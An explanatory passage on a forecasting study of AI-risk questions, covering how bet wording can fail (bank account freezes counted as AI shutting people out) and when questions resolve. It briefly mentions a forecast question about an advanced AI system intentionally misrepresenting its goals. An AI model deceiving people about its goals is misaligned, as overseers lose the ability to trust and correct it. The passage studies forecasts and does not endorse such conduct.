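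A bet works only if its wording captures what both sides care about. One of the five conditions for AI shutting people out is that AI keeps at least 1% of a country's population from using a non-trivial part of their money for a year. According to the question's text, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019/2020, which is more than 1% of the UK population. If banks handed such checks to AI and the freezes lasted long enough, the question could resolve "yes" without anything the expert feared having happened. A sceptic who then refused to raise his estimate would be breaking his promise, but for a good reason. Reputational bets can discourage excuses, but someone still has to judge whether a sceptic's explanation is valid.

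### Waiting for the first results

No scored results from the published tree seem to be available yet. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their extinction forecasts by as much as they predicted.

A few of the 75 questions have deadlines in 2026 and 2027. One asks whether at least two of three developments will have occurred by 2026, one of which is the commercial use of at least three apps written solely by AI. These questions didn't reach the longer surveys, so the superforecasters made only one-minute forecasts for them. None of the questions in the longer surveys is due before 2030, though some can resolve "yes" sooner. For example, a question about deceptive behaviour by AI could resolve "yes" as soon as a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems intentionally misrepresented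 its goals. Experts gave this question a 66% chance of a "yes" and superforecasters 32%, so that outcome would favour the experts by about 2 to 1.
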